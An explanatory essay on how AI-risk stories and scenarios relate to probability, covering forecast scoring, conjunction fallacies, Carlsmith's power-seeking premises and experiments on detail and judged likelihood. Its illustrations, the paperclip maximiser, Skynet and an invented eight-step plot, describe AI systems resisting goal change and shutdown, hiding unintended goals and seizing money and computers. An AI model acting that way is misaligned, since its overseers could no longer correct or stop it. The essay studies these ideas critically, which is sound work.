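# Science-fiction scenarios and AI risk: what stories convey about probability and expertise

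## Stories, scenarios and probability forecasts

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on stories. Some are films in which machines turn on their makers. Others are philosophers' thought experiments, or month-by-month accounts of the next few years, written as if by a later historian. People call nearly all of them scenarios, meaning descriptions of a sequence of future events, with or without a claim about how likely those events are. These scenarios share the theme of AI risk, the possibility that AI systems cause very large harm, up to human extinction, because people misuse them or lose control of them.

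A reader may hope to learn from such a story how likely its events are and whether the writer is in a position to know. How much the story helps depends a good deal on what kind of scenario it is, and there are at least four kinds.

### Four things called a scenario

*The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels are entertainment. Skynet, a malevolent artificial mind, sends killer robots to hunt people down, and viewers set aside the question of whether any of it is true. Yet people also use the film in real arguments. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from new technology, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk had a Terminator in it. Sceptics use the film too. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that critics often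 attack film plots instead of the actual hypotheses, and that some even attribute those plots to authors who had disowned them. On Eden's account, the serious hypotheses nearly all concern machines that are indifferent to people, so showing that Skynet is silly does not refute them.

An illustrative story is one told to show how something could happen, without claiming that it will. The best-known example in AI risk is the paperclip maximiser, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used to make a point about superintelligence, his term for an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In the story, programmers make a mistake and build a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It resists with all its might any attempt to change that goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

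Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave no probability for the paperclip scenario. He wrote that a machine with such an arbitrary goal "seems perfectly possible", and he used the example to question the assumption that a very capable mind must have human-like motives. The objection that no stationery firm will ever own such a machine therefore does not address his argument, which depends on whether capable minds can have arbitrary goals.

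A narrative forecast is a scenario that its authors offer as their best guess at what will happen. A famous example is *AI 2027*, which a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It is an account, with dates, of companies racing to superintelligence, and the plot forks near the end. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the Lawfare podcast that it was one of many possible futures and the one that seemed most likely to the authors, though the real future would probably differ from it in many ways. His co-author Eli Lifland gave more detail on AXRP, an interview podcast on AI safety, in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that on the large questions the team wrote down roughly what they thought most likely, then filled in details they thought individually unlikely. One such detail was the precise goals the AI systems end up with, to which he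 recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20%. The authors are also less confident about the later parts of the plot. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last point in the scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, and the plot runs to 2030.

Planners use the word "scenario" in another sense, for one of several futures they consider side by side. They check whether a plan would still work in each one, and no single scenario has to be likely. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Ord (2026) gives a small example, contrasting a world in which AI transforms everything in 2028 with one in which it does so in 2035. In 2028, the United States probably has the same president as today, and the industry has the same leading companies. By 2035, China may have overtaken the West in chips, a crash may have wiped out today's front-runners, and the public may want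 quite different laws. A policy built around today's politicians could work well in 2028 but be useless in 2035.

The AI Futures Project has run more than 30 table-top exercises in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the months after April 2027. In some runs the governments hand power to the leading company, in some the AI follows human intentions, and a few end in a world war. How often each ending occurs depends on who was playing and where the organisers chose to start, so these frequencies should not be treated as probabilities.

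The four kinds overlap. Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* has two endings partly because its authors feared a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. Ord, a sympathetic reader, calls it an illustrative scenario, while Kokotajlo calls it a scenario forecast. The label matters because a missed date counts against a forecast but hardly against an illustration.

### Forecasts with numbers, and how to score them

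A quantified forecast is a probability, or a spread of probabilities, for an outcome defined well enough to check, such as "a 70% chance of rain at the airport tomorrow." A vague statement like "unsettled weather ahead" barely qualifies, if at all.

It may seem that nobody can ever mark a 70% forecast wrong, since both rain and sunshine fit it. A meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau solved this problem long ago. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to hedge or to play the system. For every possible outcome, take the stated probability and subtract 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not. Square the result, add up the squares, and average over all the forecasts:

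P = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

In this formula n is the number of forecasts, fᵢⱼ is the probability stated on occasion i for outcome j, and Eᵢⱼ is the 1 or the 0. A forecaster who gives 70% to rain and 30% to a dry day scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if it rains. If it stays dry the score is 0.98. Low is good: 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, the mark for someone who was certain and wrong. (Many later writers count only one of the two squares in a yes-or-no question, which halves everything and gives a scale from 0 to 1.)

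Because the errors are squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she states 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she says rain is certain, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.60, which is higher and therefore worse.

Calibration, a related idea, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days to which they give a 70% chance of rain. Brier made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts and concluded that the forecaster needed to adjust his scale. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell wet days from dry ones. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated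 and would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts got a better score, 0.19, because they separated the wet occasions from the dry ones reasonably well.

Judging calibration takes a series of forecasts, not just one. Forecasts written in prose are even harder to judge. For worded forecasts such as a five-day outlook, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather researchers, lists checking by eye and sorting into categories. It reserves probabilistic methods for forecasts that contain probabilities. Anyone scoring a narrative forecast has to do much the same, splitting the story into separate claims and checking each one.

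### An invented forecast beside an invented story

In a made-up example, a forecaster gives these odds for the year when an AI system will first be able to do a software engineer's entire job.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later (or never) | 43% | – |

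The mode is the single most likely value. Here it is 2027, provided that the 43% is spread over many years, none of which gets more than 20%. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall below or above. Here it is 2030, because the cumulative probability passes 50% during that year. A forecaster can therefore truthfully answer "2027" or "2030" to what sounds like the same question, without any change in beliefs.

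Now let the same forecaster write a story set in the likeliest year:

> In the spring of 2027 a company finishes a system that writes, tests and repairs all of its code. The managers keep it secret for six weeks. A departing engineer tells a rival, which drops its safety tests to catch up. By November both firms are running thousands of copies whose work hardly anyone reads.

The forecaster chose the most likely year for the story, but that year still has an 80% chance of being wrong. Adding details such as the six weeks and the engineer can only lower the probability of the whole story. Brier's method penalizes reading the story as a prediction. If the table is right, a reader who takes the story to mean "2027, for certain" would score 0 one time in five and 2 the other four times, for an average of 1.6. The table's own expected score is about 0.73.

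The table gives probabilities, which the story does not. The table's largest entry is "later", a possibility the story leaves out. A reader can also check the table afterwards, compare it with someone else's, or use it to work out how much to spend on being ready by 2028. But the table gives no causes, so two people could agree on every figure for incompatible reasons and never find out. The story prompts useful arguments that a figure of 20% does not, such as whether managers would really keep quiet, or whether a disclosure law would have broken the chain of events at that point.

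Kokotajlo's actual forecast has the same lopsided shape. Ord reproduces his probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects that most people hear a named year as a deadline rather than as one point in so wide a range, and may start complaining that nothing has happened once that year passes.

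AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes the Guardian, the Independent and others for comparing the group's old modal year with the output of a newer model run with median settings, and reporting the gap as a delay. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so part of the delay was real, but part came from comparing different kinds of number. The group concedes that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

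The story is set in 2027 partly for practical reasons. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began drafting, and that the median moved later before publication, but changing the whole plot would have been a lot of work. A commenter under Ord's essay gives a better reason. He says that when he estimates a project will take six months, the plan he writes out step by step often takes only four. The other two months are for delays, several of which he can't foresee and so can't include in the plan. A story made of steps will tend to place events too early for the same reason.

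Lifland described a second distortion, in which a writer who always chooses the most likely next step produces a plot that can be unrealistically calm. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, such a writer will never include it. Over two years, however, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* had too few strange events, and adds that including more would have given critics more to mock.

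### Films, scenarios and odds of extinction in late 2026

These distinctions might have concerned only specialists if extinction odds had not become front-page news. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10% or more. Within days, commentators brought films into the discussion. R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), an op-ed of 18 September, opens with dystopian movies and then turns to Coxon's warning. In The Irish Times, the writer Mark O'Connell discussed science fiction, the paperclip maximiser and the 10% in one column. He did not believe the forecast and proposed reading the apocalypse as a metaphor for capitalism. That may be a good metaphor, but that has no bearing on whether 10% is too high.

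Reports of the forecast gave different deadlines. Another column in The Irish Times gave 2030, while Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* gave ten years. These are different claims, because a 10% chance over ten years would mean roughly 4% by 2030 if the yearly risk were constant.

Forecasts often define the outcome as loosely as the date. People in the field call their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe p(doom), but Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some of them use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The highest figure he collects is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, told CNN in August that his number was 10–20%,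 but also said that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's 10–20% on the Senate floor as expert testimony for a pause in advanced AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed by The Irish Times, thinks the wide spread of forecasts shows that the forecasters are clueless. She compares a group of nine expert forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance of a catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200, with a study of 89 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and other experts, which produced a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century. She thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth. That is reasonable, but it implies that some people's forecasts deserve more trust than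 others', and the obvious reason to trust superforecasters more is their record of scored forecasts.

Scoring is least useful for forecasts of human extinction, where the public most wants it. If humanity goes extinct by 2100, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. If it survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance will score 0.02 on that question, and one who gave it 0.38% will score about 0.00003. A gap of about 0.02 on a single question, after a wait of more than seventy years, would be very weak evidence of which forecaster was better.

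## What a story can and cannot say about probability

If scores cannot settle the odds of extinction, people have to weigh the arguments, and many of those arguments remind people of films. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, complained about this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that more than half the time when he raised the subject, the first thing he heard was a mention of the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. The fallacy in his title is treating events in a story as if somebody had observed them.

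People mistakenly use *The Terminator* as a precedent, though hardly any of them believe the film. Yudkowsky notes that viewers did not spend 29 August 1997, the date nuclear war breaks out in the series, in fallout shelters. Yet they answer "suppose we build a very smart AI" with "but didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" To him, this sounds just like somebody citing a war on another planet, or the fall of some Italian city-state in the fourteenth century.

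Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In an argument about whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had the technology and did not seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional person as if he were real.

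Vinge's choice to write the character that way is still weak evidence of what Vinge thinks, and a reader can estimate how weak. If a reader considers Vinge well informed and puts the chance that such implants will disappoint at 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. Such a novelist might write a feeble character 50% of the time if implants were going to disappoint, and 40% of the time if they weren't, since feeble characters are useful in plots. The reader should then multiply the odds by 50/40, which raises the probability from 10% to about 12%. If the novelist knew nothing about implants, the factor would be 1 and the probability should stay at 10%.

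### One line of events

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that a storyteller cannot write "I don't know". A character can be ignorant of a fact, but the author has to decide it. To show what a story would look like if it expressed the author's uncertainty, he invents a hero who boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Real authors pick one weapon, and they make many more such choices over three hundred pages. People then refer to all those choices by a short title, as if they were a single assumption.

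This objection is too strong as a complaint about stories in general. Histories, court judgments and most essays, including Yudkowsky's, also contain no probability distributions. An author can also say "I don't know" outside the story, as *AI 2027* does in its accompanying forecasts. The objection does hold against a reader who takes a story's single line of events as an estimate, and more careful writing would not solve that problem.

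A film can also affect what people argue about. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which he compared to asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Someone who starts with *The Matrix* will soon be discussing who would win a war between people and robots, and probably won't ask how many kinds of mind a programmer could build or how people might prevent the war.

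Yudkowsky's best example is the Borg, the cold cyborgs of *Star Trek*. A journalist who hears about brain-computer interfaces wonders whether the future will contain Borg. It would be more useful to ask how anyone knows that computer-assisted telepathy makes people less nice. Yudkowsky also thinks that two hours of film can badly distort a viewer's judgement of probability, but he offers no experiment on films to support this psychological claim.

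### Why "The Matrix, yes or no?" starts too late

Yudkowsky argues that anyone who starts from the plot of *The Matrix* and asks whether AIs will put people into capsules has jumped to "a 100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence that would make it worth considering.

A bit here is a factor of two. In twenty questions, a well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers can pick out one object from about a million (2²⁰). A hundred answers can pick out one from 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A 100-bit proposition is that specific, and its odds before any evidence are about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰.

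Evidence multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the proposition is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

An observation that is twice as likely if the proposition is true doubles the odds, so it counts as one bit.

| Bits of evidence so far | Odds for the proposition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 50 | 1 to 2⁵⁰ | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
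| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 105 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

The first 98 bits of evidence raise the proposition's probability from almost zero to 20%, and seven more raise it to 97%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to identify which possibility deserves attention. A debate that opens with "*The Matrix*, yes or no?" skips that step and starts at the last few rows of the table.

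The figure of 100 bits is only an illustration; nobody has measured it for *The Matrix*. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much of the plot the speaker means. Capsules, a simulated city and machines that live off human body heat are an extremely specific combination. "Machines end up in charge and people can't get control back" is much vaguer and might need only a few bits of evidence. Someone who says "something like *The Matrix*" and means the vaguer claim is not skipping 98 bits of evidence, although they would do better to state that claim directly.

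### What good plots leave out

Bostrom had described a related problem five years earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential. He called it good-story bias. If television, films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the probability of outcomes that make good stories, because those outcomes feel familiar. His example of a neglected outcome is humankind going extinct without warning and with no successor. This "wouldn't be much fun to watch", he wrote, but he thought it might be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots.

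Stories also tend to leave out events that have no protagonist. In an appendix, Bostrom sketches one such outcome in eleven steps. Machine intelligences, and human minds copied into computers, could reproduce almost instantly. Those that spent all their resources on growth would outcompete those that kept some for play or other "hobbies". In the end, nothing that people now value might be left, even though nobody had attacked anyone. Bostrom says the steps are not a rigorous proof and calls them "something like a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments".

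The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a nearer-term case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report on whether AI systems might take power from people. In his scenario, many separate systems each do limited harm, and the harm adds up to a catastrophe that no single system or decision caused. This would be hard to tell as a story about a hero fighting a villain.

Stories also leave out undramatic successes, which would be hard to sell as films. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure and that people will contain the damage. Companies might then recall products and governments might tighten the law, which could be enough to avert catastrophe. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

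These dull successes weaken part of Bostrom's conclusion. He argued that correcting for the bias should shift probability towards the risks that are hardest to turn into a story that sells, and might raise the overall probability of existential disaster. The shift seems right, but the overall increase does not follow, because survival through committee meetings is as undramatic as sudden extinction, and a reader who gives more credence to boring outcomes has to give more to both. Bostrom also had no measure of the bias's size, and he described the evidence on how people misjudge risk as ambiguous. His argument is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a scenario is realistic, but it is no basis for deciding whether to raise or lower an estimate of the probability of extinction, or by how much.

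### Improbable plots and probable endings

The conjunction rule is the firmest piece of logic in this area. Two things together can never be more probable than either of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every possible future in which both A and B happen is also one in which A happens, so the combination cannot be more probable than A alone. People often judge the combination to be more probable, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. The probability of a plot with several steps is the probability of the first step, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on.

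Here is an invented plot in which every step has an 80% chance, given the steps before it.

| Step | Chance that the plot gets this far |
|---|---|
| A company builds an AI system that can run its research | 80% |
| A rival comes close to catching up | 64% |
| The company cuts its safety tests short | 51% |
| The system turns out to have goals nobody intended | 41% |
| It hides them | 33% |
| The company puts it to work everywhere | 26% |
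| It gains control of money and computers | 21% |
| Nobody manages to shut it down | 17% |

If a plot depends on eight steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole plot has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A reader who finds each step plausible may still finish the story thinking the plot is likely.

An outcome can be likely even if any particular story of how it happens is improbable. A detailed account of a 95-year-old man's death, in which he catches pneumonia on the night train to Vienna in the second week of March, is almost certainly false, but the man is still very likely to die within twenty years. Sceptics who show that a story's plot is improbable often make the mistake of dismissing its ending as well.

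When stories are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can both come true, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their chances. If forty such stories each have a 1% chance and all end with people losing control of AI, that ending is 40% likely. A critic could correctly say that each story is 99% likely to be false and still badly underestimate the chance of that ending.

Adding the probabilities of forty stories, each with a 1% chance of coming true, gives a correct total of 40% only if the stories are mutually exclusive. If they are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If all forty describe the same event with different details, and come true together or not at all, the chance is 1%. Two stories that differ only in the name of the company may be technically exclusive, but they describe the same route to disaster and should split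 its probability between them.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, applies the point about endings to AI in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted as So8res (2022). In his view, most possible outcomes end in ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board), and humanity has to steer a narrow course to avoid it. He put the chance of ruin within current lifetimes above 90%. The structure of the argument is sound, and it answers anyone who rejects the danger because one story about it is far-fetched. But many routes to ruin can still add up to a small total probability, so a figure above 90% depends on how likely each route is.

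### How long chains mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a plot can also mislead, an error Yudkowsky called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who wants an event to look unlikely can divide it into many stages, ask for a probability for each, and multiply them to get a tiny product, even though each probability seemed moderate.

Yudkowsky blamed three errors. People estimate the probability of each stage on its own, instead of its probability given that all the earlier stages happened. They overlook other possible routes to the same result. They also avoid extreme figures, so they give 80% to a stage that should get 98%.

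The last error can greatly distort an estimate. If one step of a plot has a 90% chance and somebody splits it into five smaller steps, each needs a probability of about 98% to keep the total at 90%. Few people will give five estimates that high. If they say 80% for each, the estimate for the original step drops from 90% to 33%, though the step is no less likely than before.

Yudkowsky's main example was Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, who had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver judged Trump's chances in the later stages using his initial picture of the race. If Trump had already won the early contests, that picture was wrong, and his chances in the later stages should have been higher. This diagnosis seems fair, although Trump's victory alone cannot prove it, since unlikely things sometimes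 happen.

The other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could be revived. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman quoted and answered the criticisms in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He said each probability was conditional on the earlier steps, as a footnote had explained, and that he could see no other serious route to revival. He also said he wasn't looking for reasons to say no, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

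Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine having watched three surprising things happen and then judge the fourth, and that the many "other" categories in his first attempt together came to a 75% chance of failure. But he defended the method because businesses use it all the time to estimate how many people will get through each step towards a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure. That is a good defence where there are records for each step, as in a business, but nobody has records of how often AI systems with unintended goals get past their makers.

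Carlsmith's report allows a partial test because it derives its estimate from six premises, each conditional on the ones before. In 2023 the forecasting firm Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to forecast the same premises. Carlsmith compared the results with his own estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

| Premise, in short | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
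|---|---|---|
| AI systems able to plan and act strategically are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do at least a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
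| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall figure is about five times what their own premises imply. The fallacy would produce a gap in that direction, but so could the way the answers were combined. The premise figures are medians, and the product of medians can differ from the median of the products. For example, three forecasters might give two premises probabilities of 10% and 10%, 30% and 80%, and 80% and 30%. If each forecaster is consistent, their overall estimates are 1%, 24% and 24%, so the median is 24%. But the median for each premise is 30%, and 30% times 30% is 9%.

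Much of the disagreement also has little to do with prediction. Carlsmith regards the sixth premise, whether humanity losing all power would count as an existential catastrophe, as largely a question of ethics. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for this premise, the product of their estimates would have been 0.5%.

A probability estimate can also depend on which outcome is broken into steps. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's layout may push readers towards low estimates because it asks what must go wrong for catastrophe to happen. The reviewer would rather ask what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The difference is large with moderate numbers. If catastrophe needs eight failures at 80% each, its chance is 17%. If safety needs eight successes at 80% each, its chance is 17% and the chance of catastrophe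 is 83%. A forecaster who finds both sets of numbers reasonable has contradicted himself, which he can discover by trying both layouts.

Adding stories together can lead to the opposite abuse. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a writer using the name TFD points out that listing many routes to an event and setting each probability a little too high can make the event look likely. Hardly anyone can feel the difference between 0.25% and 1%, but if the forty stories from earlier deserved 0.25% each instead of 1%, their shared ending would have a 10% chance instead of 40%. TFD says people rarely do the sum openly. More often they call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and leave the listener to imagine a large total. One remedy is to list the stories that end well and estimate their probabilities in the same way. If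 the good and bad endings add up to more than 100%, some of the estimates are too high.

### What a story can prove

If someone claims that a certain kind of case is impossible, a story can refute the claim by describing one coherent case, however rare such cases are.

A story can refute a general claim by providing a counterexample, as Asimov's "Liar!" does. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, uses the story to show a weakness in Asimov's First Law, which forbids robots to harm people. The robot in the story will hurt someone whether it tells the truth or hides it, and the law does not specify how to choose. Because the gap is in the rule itself, even an imaginary robot is enough to refute the idea that a plain ban on harm would always determine what a machine should do.

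A story can also show that a mechanism makes sense, even to readers who don't believe the story. King Midas gets exactly what he asked for, and it ruins him because his request left out nearly everything else he cared about. Whether real AI systems would fail in this way is a factual question, and AISafety.info notes that people still dispute it, partly because today's language models seem to understand what users intend.

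This kind of proof has a weakness when the plot depends on facts about the world. Writing that a machine broke into every bank by lunchtime doesn't show that a machine could do it. Carlsmith handles this problem well. He lists ways an AI system might gain power, calls the discussion "science-fiction-y", and offers the examples only as illustrations. He then explains what each would depend on. Successful hacking depends on the computer defences at the time. Getting more computing power might require chip factories that cost billions of dollars, and large laboratories are hard to hide. He included the list partly to show how much can prevent a system that seeks power from getting it.

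A story that states its conditions shows that they would be sufficient for its outcome. For example, it might show how a series of steps would lead to that outcome if defences were weak and computing power were easy to rent unnoticed. People who disagree can then argue about the conditions, which is more productive than arguing about whether the story sounds like a film.

In *The Terminator*, Skynet fights back when people try to switch it off. AISafety.info uses this to illustrate instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, including power and staying switched on. The film can help viewers understand why one such agent might resist, but no number of such stories can show that most would. The argument that AI threatens humanity depends on the much stronger claim that capable systems would tend to seek power on a scale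 that disempowers people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of the thesis and concludes that none of them establishes a version strong enough for that argument. Others disagree, but the film isn't evidence for either side.

Stories are useful for finding conflicts between remedies, even without probabilities. The blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers several bad futures together because a measure that helps in one can make another worse. Restricting the most powerful models to governments and trusted companies might keep them from dangerous users, but in a story where the danger is a small group holding too much power, the same restriction helps that group. Two short plots are enough to show that the restriction wouldn't necessarily make people safer. Deciding whether to adopt it also takes some idea of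 how likely each future is, which the plots don't provide.

### The case for mentioning films anyway

People who bring up films to explain an idea usually defend the habit by saying it's faster. It takes several minutes to explain from scratch that a person's entire world might be a simulation, and about two seconds to ask whether they have seen *The Matrix*. But the reference also brings to mind all the parts of the film that the speaker didn't mean.

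*The Terminator* is the usual test case. AISafety.info reports that many people in the field dislike the comparison because Skynet is seen as malicious in popular culture and because killer robots in human form are an unlikely weapon. Others, including the journalist Matt Yglesias, point out that Skynet attacks people because they threaten its goals, and that competition makes its creation hard to avoid. Both sides are right about the film. A speaker can add one sentence about which part is relevant, such as "I mean the arms race, not the robots", and still keep most of the time saved by the comparison. Yudkowsky's objection has little force if the speaker then supports the claim about an arms race with evidence from outside the film.

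A better defence of science fiction is that people who avoid it still have assumptions about the future. Many of them picture the present with faster gadgets, and anything else strikes them as absurd. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, adds that academics mostly avoid the more distant future because it is hard to say anything rigorous about it. Most of the discussion therefore takes place in science fiction. He singles out hard science fiction, whose writers try to stay realistic, and the loose community around it that tries to make projections fit the best understanding of the world.

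This defence fits Yudkowsky's argument about bits better than it may seem to. He wanted people to search widely before fixing on one possibility. A single film narrows that search, but a reader who knows a hundred incompatible futures at least no longer assumes there is only one. Those hundred stories still omit some of the same possibilities, because writers borrow from each other and all need to hold an audience. The stories make a decent list of things to think about, but the share that end in disaster would mostly reflect what publishers buy, not how likely disaster is.

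## Experiments on detail, imagined scenarios and judged likelihood

Yudkowsky's complaint about films was partly a claim about psychology. Psychologists have run many experiments on the simpler question of whether an event seems more likely when someone adds detail to it or asks people to imagine it. Most of these experiments used a sentence or two instead of a film, and the classic ones were not about AI.

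### Professional forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul gave probabilities for events in the following year. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the other group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year.

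Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, which violates the conjunction rule that two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern when they asked forecasters about a drop in US oil consumption, with or without a rise in oil prices. They found it again when they asked 245 Canadian students about a deadly flood in North America, with or without a California earthquake as its cause.

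| Event | Added cause | Estimate for the event alone | Estimate for the event and the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

These figures are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers can't dominate.

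Adding the Polish invasion more than tripled the estimate, and even that understates the inconsistency. If the forecasters believed that half of all possible breaks in relations would involve an invasion of Poland, their 0.47% for both events would imply 0.94% for a break from any cause, nearly seven times the other group's estimate. The extra detail made the event seem more likely, but the forecasters still gave it less than one chance in 200.

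Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people find it easier to judge how likely a break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and that this fairly high probability raises their estimate for the two events together. They suggested that the oil effect was smaller because a large fall in consumption makes people think of a price rise even when nobody mentions one.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The first group may well not have thought of Poland, and the second group may have learned something from the reminder. If so, the first group's estimate was too low because they had forgotten a route to the event. Showing each person one version also resembles how people normally meet scenarios, since a reader of a detailed story about AI doesn't usually have a less detailed version to compare it with.

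### Linda the bank teller

In the best-known experiment on the conjunction fallacy, the same person compares a short statement with a more detailed version of it. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

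Of 142 students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. They may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", since the other option mentioned feminism, in which case their answer was not an error. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to prevent that misunderstanding.

| Version of the question | People | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 students | 85% |
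| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
| The same, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 students | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 students | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

The fall from 82% to 57% suggests that misreading might explain some of the errors, but clearly not all. Another 58 students read an argument for each answer. The first was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The second, which 65% found more convincing, was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller.

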